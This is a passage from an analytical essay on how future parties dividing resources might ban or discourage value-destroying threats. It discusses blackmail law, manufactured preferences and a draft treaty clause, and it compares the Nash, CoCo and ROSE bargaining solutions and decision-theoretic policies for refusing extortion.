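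Nozick also holds that people who lose out from a ban on risky acts may be due compensation, but not for what they could have charged for abstaining. If we extend that to a ban on threats, the others would not owe Alice the 9.45 she stood to gain from threatening Bob. They might still have to pay her something to get her to sign, but justice wouldn't require it.

### Where existing law stops

Forethought observes that current law on blackmail and duress does not exclude value-destroying threats. Duress, for example, generally means that someone entered a contract unwillingly or with no reasonable alternative. A court that looked only at Bob's own safety and property would find that he had a reasonable alternative, because he could refuse and let Alice do as she liked with her animals.

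Krauss (2019), in *Moral Market Design*, describes a similar real case. In 2005 someone posted photographs of his rabbit, Toby, on a website and announced that he would kill and eat Toby unless people sent him $50,000. American extortion law covers threats to the victim's own person or property. It also covers money obtained through fear, but the law professor Stephen Sachs thought that counting distress about another man's rabbit as "fear" would make the crime far too broad. Sachs proposed a new offence, "extortionate destruction", for such cases.

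Forethought's doubt that an objective line can be found may be too strong, because the law draws similar lines elsewhere. People may generally build fences that their neighbours find ugly, but courts have sometimes ruled against fences built to spite a neighbour or to extract payment for taking them down. Larissa Katz, another legal scholar, explains these rulings through the doctrine of *abuse of right*, under which owners have no authority to use their property for the sole reason that it will harm someone else. So a line based on purpose seems possible, at least where the purpose is plain. However, a party who knows where the line is can change its purposes, or appear to.

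### Manufactured preferences

A *manufactured preference* is a taste for a harmful act that someone acquires or feigns to get something in return for giving it up. It is probably the most serious problem for any definition that depends on motive. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* points out that people who make threats have an incentive to become sadistic, so that their threats look like offers.

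In the first example, mistreating the animals left Alice 1 worse off because she got nothing out of it. If she came to enjoy it, and the enjoyment was worth 3 to her, carrying out the threat would leave her 2 better off. Bob would then believe her without a commitment. She would go ahead even if he were known to refuse, so her demand for 10 would pass as an offer under the known-refusal test.

The commenter also gives the natural reply, which is to apply the test at an earlier date. Alice would not have acquired the taste if she had been certain that nobody would ever pay her to give it up. The animals would then have been safe, so her demand is a threat. This seems right in principle, but in practice somebody would have to find out why a party acquired its tastes, perhaps many generations earlier.

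Alice might also just exaggerate a habit she already has. Krauss proposes a market in which people pay others to stop doing things that the buyers consider immoral and the sellers consider morally neutral. If a meat-eater values eating meat at $50 and a vegetarian would pay $100 for him to stop, both gain from a deal at any price in between. Krauss recognises that this invites what he calls moral extortion, since the meat-eater could threaten to buy hundreds of pounds of meat and throw it away unless someone paid him much more. This doesn't worry Krauss much, because he expects that courts could treat such conduct like spite fences, and that the pressure on them to do so would grow with the market. That may work against a man who throws away meat in front of witnesses, but courts would probably find it harder to identify extortion by someone who eats a little more each year.

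Pretending to have a taste would usually be easier than acquiring one. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, explains why the pretence would be hard to detect. In his example, Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty on condition that Paul becomes a vegetarian. They need to trust each other about the facts, such as whether Paul is still avoiding meat. They also need what Ord calls *counterfactual trust*, which means each has to believe that the other would not have done their part anyway.

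Ord is concerned with ordinary uncertainty about what people would have done, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. But the same uncertainty gives each side a reason to misstate its values. Paul gets a better deal if he seems more attached to meat than he is, and Victoria does if she seems less concerned about poverty. Ord thinks contract law can't solve this, because a contract can require an act but can't establish what would have happened without it. He expects the problem to be smallest when the deal is short, perhaps a year, and when the parties are friends or know each other's character. Parties dividing galaxies would presumably be strangers making very long deals.

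Another possible remedy is to limit the price. Nozick would let an author who has learned someone's secret charge for leaving it out of a book, but only as much as he loses in royalties. It isn't obvious why the neighbour who truly wants his ugly structure should be free to ask for more. Under such a limit, Alice could charge 2 instead of 10 for giving up her new pleasure in mistreating animals. But the stronger her taste, the higher the limit. If she made the enjoyment worth 12, she could charge 11. Nozick himself says that a writer who delights in revealing secrets may charge differently. He denies that the same argument would help a racketeer who enjoys his work, but only because the violence is forbidden anyway. Mistreating animals might not be forbidden in Alice's territory.

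Harmful tastes could also spread without anyone planning it. Suppose some communities happen to enjoy things that others find terrible, and the others pay them to stop. The paid communities will have more to spend on growth than communities with harmless tastes, and over time there will be more of them. A rule against manufactured preferences would not apply, because no one faked or acquired a taste in order to be paid, but the payments would still have made the problem worse.

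### A sample clause

The following draft combines the known-refusal test with the exceptions that the six cases seem to need.

> No party may do, prepare or announce an act that is seriously bad by another party's values if it would not do so without the prospect of a concession from that party or any other. If a party would do the act anyway but does more of it because of that prospect, this clause covers the excess. A party may not justify an act by a taste or practice that it adopted because of that prospect. This clause does not apply to withholding goods, services or trade from another party, or to proportionate measures against an attack or a breach of this agreement.

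The clause does not mention a demand, so it covers more than the definition of a threat as a conditional commitment. If it required a demand, Alice could avoid it by announcing that she was going to demolish the temple on Friday and waiting for Bob to suggest a payment, much as the neighbour does in Scrutton's example. The words "any other" cover the neighbour who hopes that someone in the street will pay.

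The music lover may keep playing and may accept $10 to stop. The neighbour who plays music only to be paid to stop breaks the clause as soon as he sets up his speakers. Alice breaks it when she announces the demolition and when she threatens the animals. The exception for withholding covers the storm warnings and the boycott, and the exception for defence covers Bob's warning. The defence exception must also cover any sanction for breaking the ban, since a sanction is itself a conditional harm.

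Without the words "from another party" in the exception, Alice could stop feeding her animals or repairing the temple and call this withholding a service. Even with those words, if Bob's life depended on Alice's storm warnings, the exception would let her charge whatever he could pay. Some parties may want a further rule for suppliers of things that others can't live without.

The wording "seriously bad by another party's values" is deliberately broad, because the parties would never agree on a list of what counts. The condition about motive limits the clause. Bob may object to anything Alice does, but his objection has no legal effect unless she is doing it to get a concession.

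Because motive is hard to prove, negotiators would be tempted to drop the motive condition and forbid anyone to take payment for giving up an act that others find seriously bad. This rule would cover the music lover, but it would also end Krauss's market and the deal between Victoria and Paul, so Paul would go on eating meat and the animals would be no better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Gorr accepted a similar result in his account of coercion. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr would call the proposal coercive.

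A still broader clause might forbid the act itself once a party had asked for money to stop it. Suppose a community sacrifices animals at a yearly festival because it believes its god requires this. Horrified outsiders ask what it would take to end the practice, and the elders name a very high price, perhaps only to close the subject. Under the broader clause, the community would lose a festival it valued for its own sake, and the outsiders would get what they wanted without paying. Parties would learn never to discuss compromise. Forethought warns that majorities could ban things they don't especially value but minorities value highly, citing the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. A loosely worded ban on threats could have the same effect while appearing to protect everyone equally.

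The narrow clause would sometimes do this too, by mistake. Suppose 100 parties ask for payment to give up some practice, and 90 are sincere while 10 have manufactured the preference. Inspectors who judge correctly nine times out of ten would condemn nine of the insincere parties and nine of the sincere ones, so half of those found guilty would be innocent. Someone who thinks that bads weigh 100 times as much as goods might accept this, particularly if the practices were cruel. The sincere parties would probably see it as a reason not to sign.

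Much would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the accuser must prove the motive, a party that carefully fakes a sincere reason will usually escape, but if the accused must prove that they would have done the same without any prospect of payment, the burden will fall most heavily on people whose practices are new or unusual. A compromise would be to presume that practices older than the agreement are sincere and to ask for evidence about later ones. But this would reward anyone who took up a harmful practice shortly before signing, and it would cast suspicion on sincere changes. For example, a party that converted to a religion requiring animal sacrifice would have to show that it had not done so for the money.

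## Rules for dividing resources that reward threats, and rules that ignore them

A ban that depends on motive will miss some threats and punish some people who made none. These errors would matter less if the parties also divided resources by a rule that did not reward threats. The best-known rules instead give more to whichever party could do the worse harm.

### What each side gets if the talks fail

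Suppose Alice and Bob can run a joint project that gives each of them 50 units of resources, but if either refuses to take part, both get nothing. They can transfer resources to each other, so they could divide the 100 units any way they like. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if bargaining fails, which here is 0 for both.

John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists the four conditions he imposed. The answer should not depend on the units in which either party measures its payoffs, and it should waste nothing. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should leave it unchanged, and a symmetrical problem should have a symmetrical answer. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement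 point.

When the parties can pay each other, their gains add up to a fixed sum, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever cooperation adds. If the total is *s* and the disagreement payoffs are *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob, Alice gets

*a* + (*s* − *a* − *b*)/2 = (*s* + *a* − *b*)/2

and Bob gets the rest. With *a* and *b* both at zero, they get 50 each.

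Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split, so Alice would gain as much from lowering Bob's disagreement payoff as from raising her own by the same amount. In Nash's 1950 version she can do neither, because the disagreement point is fixed.

### Letting the parties choose their threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the rule to situations where threats can play a role. Each party first names what it will do if they don't agree. Those two plans determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the total as before. John Harsanyi explained that this theory concerns games in which the players can make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Nash thus assumed the kind of commitment that Alice needed in the first example to make Bob believe her.

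Now suppose that, whether or not the project goes ahead, Alice can do something Bob finds terrible. It would cost her 1, and Bob would give up 100 to prevent it. (The earlier tables measured Alice's and Bob's payoffs on separate scales. A formula that subtracts one from the other needs a common scale, so both are now in units of resources.) If Alice names this act as her plan, the disagreement point becomes −1 for her and −100 for Bob. Her share is

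(100 − 1 + 100)/2 = 99.5

and Bob gets 0.5, which he accepts because it is far better than −100. Alice has gained 49.5 without doing any harm or spending anything.

Under Nash's rule, a threat can raise a player's share even if she would rather not carry it out. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives an example in which the first player can let the second choose between two outcomes, one worth 1 to her and 5 to him and the other worth 2 to her and 4 to him. She can also block both, which leaves them with nothing. If they didn't cooperate, she would never block, and he would choose the outcome that gives him 5. Under Nash's rule they get 3 each, because she can threaten to block.

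In another version, the first player loses 1 by blocking, and her share falls from 3 to 2.5. The more a threatener would lose by carrying out her threat, the weaker it is, but each extra unit of loss reduces her share by only half a unit. Alice would have to lose 100 from her harmful act, as much as Bob would, before the split returned to 50/50.

### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, reach the same result in a different way. They split a game into two games that add up to the original. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive game, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Their *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, adds the highest payoff in the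 cooperative game to what each player can guarantee in the competitive one.

The highest average payoff Alice and Bob can reach is 50. In the competitive game, Alice does best by causing the harm, which is worth (−1 + 100)/2 = 49.5 to her and −49.5 to Bob. She therefore gets 50 + 49.5 = 99.5, and Bob gets 0.5. This agrees with Nash's solution. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major solutions with variable threats coincide for two players who know each other's payoffs and can pay each other.

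In everyday cases the CoCo value seems reasonable. Kalai and Kalai imagine two hot-dog vendors who can each go to a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. One makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn $680 together if the $3 vendor had the beach and the $1 vendor went to the airport. The CoCo value gives the $3 vendor $440 and the $1 vendor $240, so the $3 vendor pays the other $160 to have the beach to himself.

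The formula causes trouble when a party can do more than compete for customers. Each additional unit of harm that Alice could do to Bob adds half a unit to her share. If she invented something that Bob would give up 1,000 units to prevent, the formula would give her 549.5, and Bob would have to provide 449.5 from his other resources. If he had none, a harm of 101 would be enough for her to take all 100 units from the project.

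*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, warns that agreeing to use the CoCo value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. In theory nobody would carry out these harms, because they serve only to shift the division of resources. But a player would be willing to spend almost half as much on developing a new harm as an opponent would pay to avoid it.

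Bob could reply by developing his own way to harm Alice. If each could make the other 100 worse off by giving up 1, the disagreement point would be −101 for both and the split would return to 50/50. But both would have spent resources on harms that cancelled out, and any breakdown in talks would be disastrous. If Alice cares only about her own territory, though, Bob may have nothing to threaten her with.

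### The condition that has to go

Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets five conditions.

- The parties waste nothing.
- A player who does better than the other in every possible outcome also gets the larger share.
- Adding a fixed sum to all of a player's payoffs adds the same sum to that player's share.
- A new option that is only a random mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
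- A player who gains an option never ends up with less.

Anyone who wants a different result must give up at least one of these conditions, and Diffractor concludes that it has to be the last. Kalai and Kalai defend that condition by imagining an arbitrator. They argue that the arbitrator should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because more options may allow a larger total payoff.

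The proof shows where this goes wrong. It starts with a case in which the harm to Bob will happen by itself and Alice can do nothing about it. Bob has a button that prevents the harm and gives Alice 99.5 of the project's proceeds and him 0.5. He would press it, because otherwise he loses 100. The proof then gives Alice all her other options, including not causing the harm. If more options can't hurt her, she must still get at least 99.5. Bob's button now adds nothing that the parties couldn't arrange with payments, so removing it changes nothing. The same argument from Bob's side gives him at least 0.5, and the two shares add up to the whole 100.

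The mistake is in the step that gives Alice her options back. Bob would give up a great deal to stop a harm that nobody could otherwise prevent, but that doesn't mean he should give up as much to someone who could simply leave him alone. Diffractor compares this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver's car has no steering wheel, through no fault of her own, any sensible opponent will swerve. Once she has a steering wheel, the opponent can insist that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes her worse off.

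### Fallbacks that each side would really choose

One way to weaken threats is to keep Nash's formula but restrict what counts as a fallback. Diffractor suggests that each party's plan for a breakdown should be the best one for itself, given the other's plan. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a *Nash equilibrium*. Alice would never give up 1 unit to cause a harm that doesn't benefit her, so the harm can't be part of her fallback, and she and Bob divide the 100 units equally.

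Diffractor prefers a looser version, the *correlated equilibrium*, in which the parties may follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, as long as neither would gain by ignoring it. Correlated equilibria are easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

Diffractor admits that there are usually many equilibria that could serve as the fallback, and no obvious way to choose among them. In a contest like chicken, one equilibrium might give Alice 10 and Bob 0, and another the reverse. If they could get a total of 20 by cooperating, the first fallback would lead to a split of 15/5 and the second to 5/15, so they would still have to argue over which to use.

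This approach also fails badly if Alice benefits even slightly from the harm. Suppose causing it leaves her 10 better off instead of 1 worse off. Causing it is then her best choice if the talks fail, so the fallback includes it and the size of the harm counts in full again. The formula gives her (100 + 10 + 100)/2 = 105 and leaves Bob with −5. A commenter on Diffractor's post noticed that the parties would therefore have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, which is the problem of manufactured preferences again.

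The same commenter disputed the idea that a threat is empty merely because the threatener would regret carrying it out. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the best policy in advance and then follow it even when a particular act looks harmful to its interests. Such an agent might have good reason to adopt a policy of never swerving. On that view, the fight assumed in Nash's solution and the CoCo value is realistic. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what really happens when talks fail. But parties that always reach agreement would never find out what that is, so the disagreement point might have to be based on talks that failed elsewhere.

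### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the *ROSE value*, short for random-order surplus extraction. A coin toss decides who moves first. Suppose it is Alice. She announces a plan, and Bob will accept any deal that leaves him slightly better off than his own best response to that plan. She can therefore keep everything else that her plan allows them to produce. The most she can secure in this way is

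*E*(Alice) = the largest value, over all her plans, of (the highest total possible under the plan − the most Bob could get for himself under the plan)

Bob then proposes that they do whatever gives the highest total of all. He lets Alice keep the amount she could have secured and takes the remainder. If Bob moves first, the roles are reversed. Averaging the two cases gives Alice

(*s* + *E*(Alice) − *E*(Bob))/2

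The formula has the same form as Nash's, but what each party could extract by moving first takes the place of the disagreement payoffs.

In the project, if Alice moves first and says she will take part, the total can be 100 and Bob could get 50 for himself, so she can secure the remaining 50. If she adds the harm to her plan, the highest total falls by 101 and Bob's best payoff falls by 100. The most she can secure then falls to 49, so the threat doesn't help her. Bob can also secure 50 by moving first, so the split is 50/50. The split would be the same if the harm were ten times as great.

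The table compares the rules for five versions of the example. Each entry gives Alice's share first and then Bob's.

| Alice's harmful act | Nash's threats and CoCo | Best-response fallback | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Costs her 1 and Bob 100 | 99.5 / 0.5 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Costs her 1 and Bob 1,000 | 549.5 / −449.5 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Gains her 10 and costs Bob 100 | 105 / −5 | 105 / −5 | 60 / 40 |
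| Gains her 10 and costs Bob 1,000 | 555 / −455 | 555 / −455 | 60 / 40 |

Under the ROSE value, Alice's share depends on what she gains from the act, not on how much Bob hates it. The ROSE value is also *continuous*, meaning a tiny change in what the parties want can't cause a large jump in the division. The best-response rule is not, since Alice's share jumps from 50 to about 100 when harming Bob changes from slightly unpleasant to slightly enjoyable for her.

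The vendor example shows that the rule affects ordinary business too. If the $3 vendor moves first, he goes to the beach. The $1 vendor could join him and earn $100, so he pays her $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If the $1 vendor moves first, she goes to the beach, where he could join her and earn $300. They would earn $440 in total if he went to the airport instead, so she can secure $140, which leaves him $540 of the $680 they can earn together. On average he gets $560 and she gets $120, compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value. Part of her CoCo share rewarded her ability to spoil his trade at the beach.

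### When one side can only pay

The strongest argument for the ROSE value applies to a simple case in which one party chooses an act and the other can only pay. Suppose Alice can choose an act that gives her 40 and Bob 10, or one that gives her 30 and Bob 60. The second produces more in total, so Bob should pay her to choose it. Under the ROSE value, he pays her 10, just enough to bring her up to the 40 she could get without a deal, and keeps 50. The CoCo value would give her 60 and Bob 30.

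Diffractor proves that 40/50 is the only possible answer if a rule meets five conditions. The first four are that nobody gets less than they can guarantee for themselves, the parties waste nothing, redundant options change nothing, and extra options never hurt Alice. The fourth is easier to accept here because only Alice acts. The fifth is *threat resistance*, which means that giving a party the power to destroy payoffs without losing anything itself does not change the result.

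1. Start with a smaller game in which Alice has a button that gives her 40 and Bob 50. She also keeps any of her acts that give Bob at least 50, which here is only the second. She can guarantee herself 40 by pressing the button, and Bob will get at least 50 whatever she does. Since the total can't exceed 90, the result must be 40/50.
2. Give Alice the power to destroy as much of her own payoff or Bob's as she likes. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
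3. Give back the acts that were missing, here the one that gives her 40 and Bob 10. She could already have reached that outcome by pressing the button and destroying 40 of Bob's payoff, so the act is redundant and the result stays the same.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Alice has lost options, so she can't get more than 40. But she can still get 40 by choosing her favourite act, so she gets exactly that. Since the parties waste nothing, Bob gets 50.

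After the last step, only the original game remains. Diffractor found that a similar proof works when both parties can act, but it needs less obvious conditions, so the argument for the rule in general relies more on its properties and how well it handles examples.

### Threats that still pay

The proof covers only threats whose harm gives the threatener nothing and reduces every outcome alike. If Alice gains 10 from a harmful act, she still receives 10 for giving it up, as the last two rows of the table show. Some people find this fair, since she loses a real opportunity. The payment is roughly Nozick's limit on what a writer may charge for silence. Paying her is much less attractive if her taste for the act was manufactured, because the rule compensates her regardless of where the taste came from.

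The ROSE value may also be too hard on people who produce things. Suppose a baker has a loaf that a customer values at $5, and he will throw it away if she doesn't take it. Because he gains nothing by throwing it away, the ROSE value gives him about a cent, while the CoCo value would split the $5 equally. If they agree on a price before he bakes, the ROSE value covers his costs but leaves him almost no profit. A supplier who asks for payment is using the power to withhold goods, and a rule that ignores the power to harm also ignores this one. The sample clause exempted withheld goods so that people could go on trading. Parties who wanted the ROSE value to apply to harms but not to trade would have to decide which acts counted as harms, as they would under a ban.

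*Conditional* threats are a deeper problem. Suppose Bob can run the project in a second way, which gives Alice 80 and leaves him 20. With no threats, the ROSE value is still 50/50. Then Alice acquires a device that harms Bob by 100 unless he chooses this second way. The highest total remains 100, because Bob can avoid the harm, but the most he can get drops from 50 to 20. Alice can now secure 80 by moving first, while Bob can still secure 50, and the split becomes 65/35. Alice therefore has a good reason to build the device but no reason to make it crueller, since the split would still be 65/35 if the harm were 1,000.

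It is hard to stop a rule from rewarding threats without also discouraging offers of rewards. A device that punishes Bob unless he does what Alice wants can have the same payoffs as one that spares him if he does. Whether Bob faces a threat or an offer depends on what would have happened to him without the device, which the payoffs don't show. Diffractor later described a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that much work on it remained.

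### Several answers, and several parties

All of this assumes that the parties can compensate each other with something whose hundredth unit is worth as much to each of them as the first. Kalai and Kalai note that their solution requires binding agreements with side payments and risk-neutral players. Parties dividing galaxies may not meet these conditions. Someone who wants a good life near home may have almost no use for a second galaxy, and someone with a sacred obligation may refuse any compensation.

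Diffractor extends the ROSE value to such cases by choosing an exchange rate between the parties' payoffs and checking that the resulting division is consistent with it. The division then hardly depends on how terrible disagreement would be, except that neither party can demand so much that the other would rather walk away. Both parties also do at least as well as they would on average if they tossed a coin and gave the winner the best outcome that the loser would still prefer to walking away. Alice and Bob could quickly check a proposed treaty against this coin toss.

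However, more than one division may qualify. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over which to use, and expects each round to leave less in dispute. But a stubborn party could threaten to wreck the whole agreement over the last small share. Diffractor says only that the others can act so that the party doesn't gain from this, which means refusing its demand at least some of the time.

With many parties, rules that reward threats become even more generous to spoilers. In *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) extend Nash's approach to large groups. They consider every way of dividing the group into two opposing teams, and credit each party with an average of what its possible teams could win. In one example, nobody produces anything unless a single official approves. A team that includes the official and a fraction *x* of the group can approve, which puts it ahead of the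 other team by 2*x* − 1 of the total output, or block everything, which leaves the teams equal. It will approve only if *x* is more than a half. Averaged over all team sizes, this gives the official a quarter of the total output.

If two officials must both approve, they get about 42% of the output between them, and their combined share approaches all of it as the number of required approvals grows. If either official's approval is enough, they get only about 8% between them. A lone official's share falls from 25% to about 6% if the expected penalty for blocking is half the output that the official destroys.

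Diffractor's first attempt at a ROSE value for many parties used the same method of opposing teams, and it failed. Suppose several people share a project and Dana would be 1 unit better off if she wrecked it. Any team she joined would have to absorb that unit as a loss to keep the project going, so almost every team would rather not have her. The method therefore gave her a payoff close to −1. She could guarantee herself 0 by wrecking the project, so she would wreck it, and everyone would lose their share when giving her 1 unit would have prevented it.

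The repaired version puts all the parties in a random order and lets each one in turn extract what it can, so nobody gets less than they can guarantee. But ten parties can move in more than 3.6 million orders, and Diffractor left open how to compute the result efficiently. Diffractor also didn't prove that a solution always exists when the parties can't pay each other freely.

Ray and Vohra (2024) limit the influence of threats in another way. In their model of bargaining among many parties, a group's members must together receive at least what the group could get on its own, but the rule does not subtract that amount before dividing the gains. If a group could get 30 alone and an equal division already gave it 40, its threat to leave would not change the division, whereas under Nash's rule it would raise the group's share.

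### Whether the parties would keep to such a rule

Alice has no reason to choose the ROSE value if the CoCo value would give her almost twice as much. The choice of rule is also a bargain, and she could use the same threat there. She might still agree to the ROSE value early, behind a veil of ignorance, just as she might agree to a ban on threats.

Theory also suggests that bargaining without an agreed rule tends to reward threats. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two parties who make offers over many rounds and can help or hurt each other until they agree and sign an enforceable contract. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type that follows a fixed plan, and an ordinary party can pretend to be one.

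Almost any efficient division could result without stubborn types, but when they exist, the result approaches Nash's division with threats as the chance of meeting one shrinks towards zero. Either party can secure nearly that share by asking for it in every round, refusing anything less, and meanwhile carrying out the threat that Nash's theory recommends. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated bargaining than in Nash's original game.

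The model assumes exactly two parties, each able to do harm during the talks. If Alice could harm Bob in every round, losing 1 herself while he lost 100, he would be under great pressure to give in, whatever he thought of her demand. But if a ban kept her from doing this, the same theory would predict an even split, since she could then threaten only to refuse to take part. An effective ban would therefore protect Bob even if the parties never agreed on a fairer formula.

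## Policies of refusing to give in to threats

A ban constrains the threatener, but a target can also make threats pointless by being known to refuse them. If Alice is sure that Bob will never give in, she can only lose by threatening him, regardless of the treaty or the formula the parties use to divide resources. If everyone who cared about distant suffering refused in this way, a ban might seem unnecessary.

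### Why a threatened party gives in

Once Alice has bound herself to mistreat the animals, refusing leaves Bob 90 worse off than conceding, so he gives in if he considers only the consequences of his next act. But she bound herself because she expected him to reason like this. If she can foresee his policy, he loses nothing with a policy of refusing and 10 with a policy of conceding.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat this as a dispute about what rational choice is. They compare three theories.

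- *Causal decision theory*: choose the act that will cause the best outcome.
- *Evidential decision theory*: choose the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen.
- *Functional decision theory*: treat your choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be able to predict, and pick the output that leads to the best outcome once you count its effect on their predictions.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmailer who holds information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment.

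Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay when the letter arrives, because the program is already running and paying $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so they get letters. A follower of functional decision theory reasons that if her way of deciding led to refusal, the blackmailer would have foreseen it and not started the program. She therefore refuses and never gets a letter.

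Another of their cases looks like blackmail but contains no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house is sound and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. A follower of evidential decision theory pays, since paying would be proof that the house is sound. But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, an owner who would refuse loses $10,000 on average, and one who would pay loses $10,990. Followers of the other two theories refuse. A ban on threats wouldn't protect the owner who pays, because the predictor never proposes to make her worse off.

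Functional decision theory doesn't always recommend refusal, because a blackmailer may mistakenly target people who would refuse. If the blackmailer starts the program against 0.09% of them, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so refusing is the better policy, even for someone who is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate is above 0.1%, paying is better. In the standard example, the harm is only ten times the demand, so Bob does better as a refuser if fewer than a tenth of the threats that would reach a known conceder would still reach him.

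Many people find it perverse to refuse once the letter has arrived. Defenders of causal decision theory say that such puzzles reward irrational people, and that a sensible person would bind herself beforehand if she could. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that followers of causal and evidential decision theory would pay to bind themselves. They see this as a flaw in both theories, because a good theory of choice shouldn't advise people to bind themselves against following it. They claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they reason. However, they have not yet formally defined fairness or found a general method for working out which events depend on a person's decision procedure.

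Parties dividing resources could probably leave this dispute over decision theory unsettled. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that followers of causal decision theory can also commit themselves in advance to resist exploitation. The competing theories give Bob different advice only if Alice makes her move before he announces a binding refusal.

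### How often Bob has to refuse

Bob doesn't have to refuse every time. If he concedes with probability *q*, Alice gains 10 with that probability and otherwise loses 1 by carrying out her threat. On average she gets

10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1

which is positive only if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. If Bob is known to concede slightly less often than that, Alice does better to leave him alone. If she threatens him anyway, he has some chance of avoiding the worst outcome.

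More generally, if a threatener would gain *g* when the target concedes and lose *c* by carrying out the threat, the threat is worthwhile on average when the target concedes with a probability above *c*/(*g* + *c*). Bob should therefore be less willing to concede to larger demands. He could concede almost half the time if Alice asked for 1, but less than once in 51 times if she asked for 50.

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the ratio of *g* to *c* is above 1, which means the threatener would gain on average even if the target conceded slightly less than half the time. The target must also lose less by conceding than it would further lose by refusing, and the harm to the target must be greater than the loss to the threatener. In the standard example, the three ratios are 10 to 1, 10 to 90 and 100 to 1, which all strongly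 favour Alice.

The next table shows how Bob's position changes with the amount Alice loses by carrying out her threat. Alice always demands 10, and the harm to Bob is always 100.

| Alice's cost of carrying out the threat | Bob can concede up to | Bob's average loss if she threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 11 | 92 |
| 10 | 1 time in 2 | 55 |
| 100 | 10 times in 11 | 18 |

If Bob always refused, he would lose 100 in every row. Conceding occasionally therefore helps him a lot against threats that would hurt both sides badly, such as a threat to start a war. It hardly helps him against someone who can cause terrible suffering in her own territory with almost no loss to herself.

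The calculation assumes that Alice must carry out her threat if Bob refuses. If she can drop it without loss, any chance of a concession makes threatening worthwhile, so Bob should always refuse such bluffs. He also needs to know roughly what she stands to gain. If he thinks his concession is worth 10 to her and it is really worth 20, he will concede often enough that she gains by threatening him. Finally, he needs a public way of choosing at random, because once she has bound herself he would always rather concede, and she may expect him to ignore the random result.

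Yudkowsky has proposed a similar rule for unfair splits. Suppose Alice and Bob will get nothing unless they agree on how to divide 100 units. Bob thinks an equal split is fair, but Alice insists on 60. If he always accepts, she will always ask for 60, but if he always refuses, they both get nothing whenever they disagree about what is fair. Under the rule, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6. Alice then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so she would do better to ask for half, and Bob still gets 40 most of the time. If she asked for 90, he would accept with a probability just under 5/9.

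Both rules hold the proposer's expected payoff just below what she would get by behaving well, which is 50 in the split and 0 in the threat. Bob can be much more lenient about the split because Alice loses 60 if he refuses it, but only 1 if he refuses her threat. Yudkowsky's rule also depends on what Bob thinks is fair. If he accepted the CoCo value as fair in the example where Alice could harm the animals, he would agree every time to keep 0.5 and give her 99.5.

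### Whether universal refusal would be enough

A threatener with many targets can profit even if most of them refuse. Suppose Alice makes separate threats against twenty people, demanding 10 from each, and carrying out a threat costs her 1. If two people concede, she gains 20 and spends 18 carrying out the other threats. She loses only if at least nineteen refuse. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an online post, adds that she may want one target to resist, since carrying out that threat would convince the other nineteen that she is serious.

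Alice is harder to deter if all twenty care about the same animals and she will spare them for a single payment of 10. If the twenty decide independently, her threat is profitable unless each of them concedes less than about one time in 210. On the other hand, Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that each target has a reason to hold out and hope that someone else will pay. Targets who can coordinate may also be able to retaliate together. But no one person can protect the animals by refusing.

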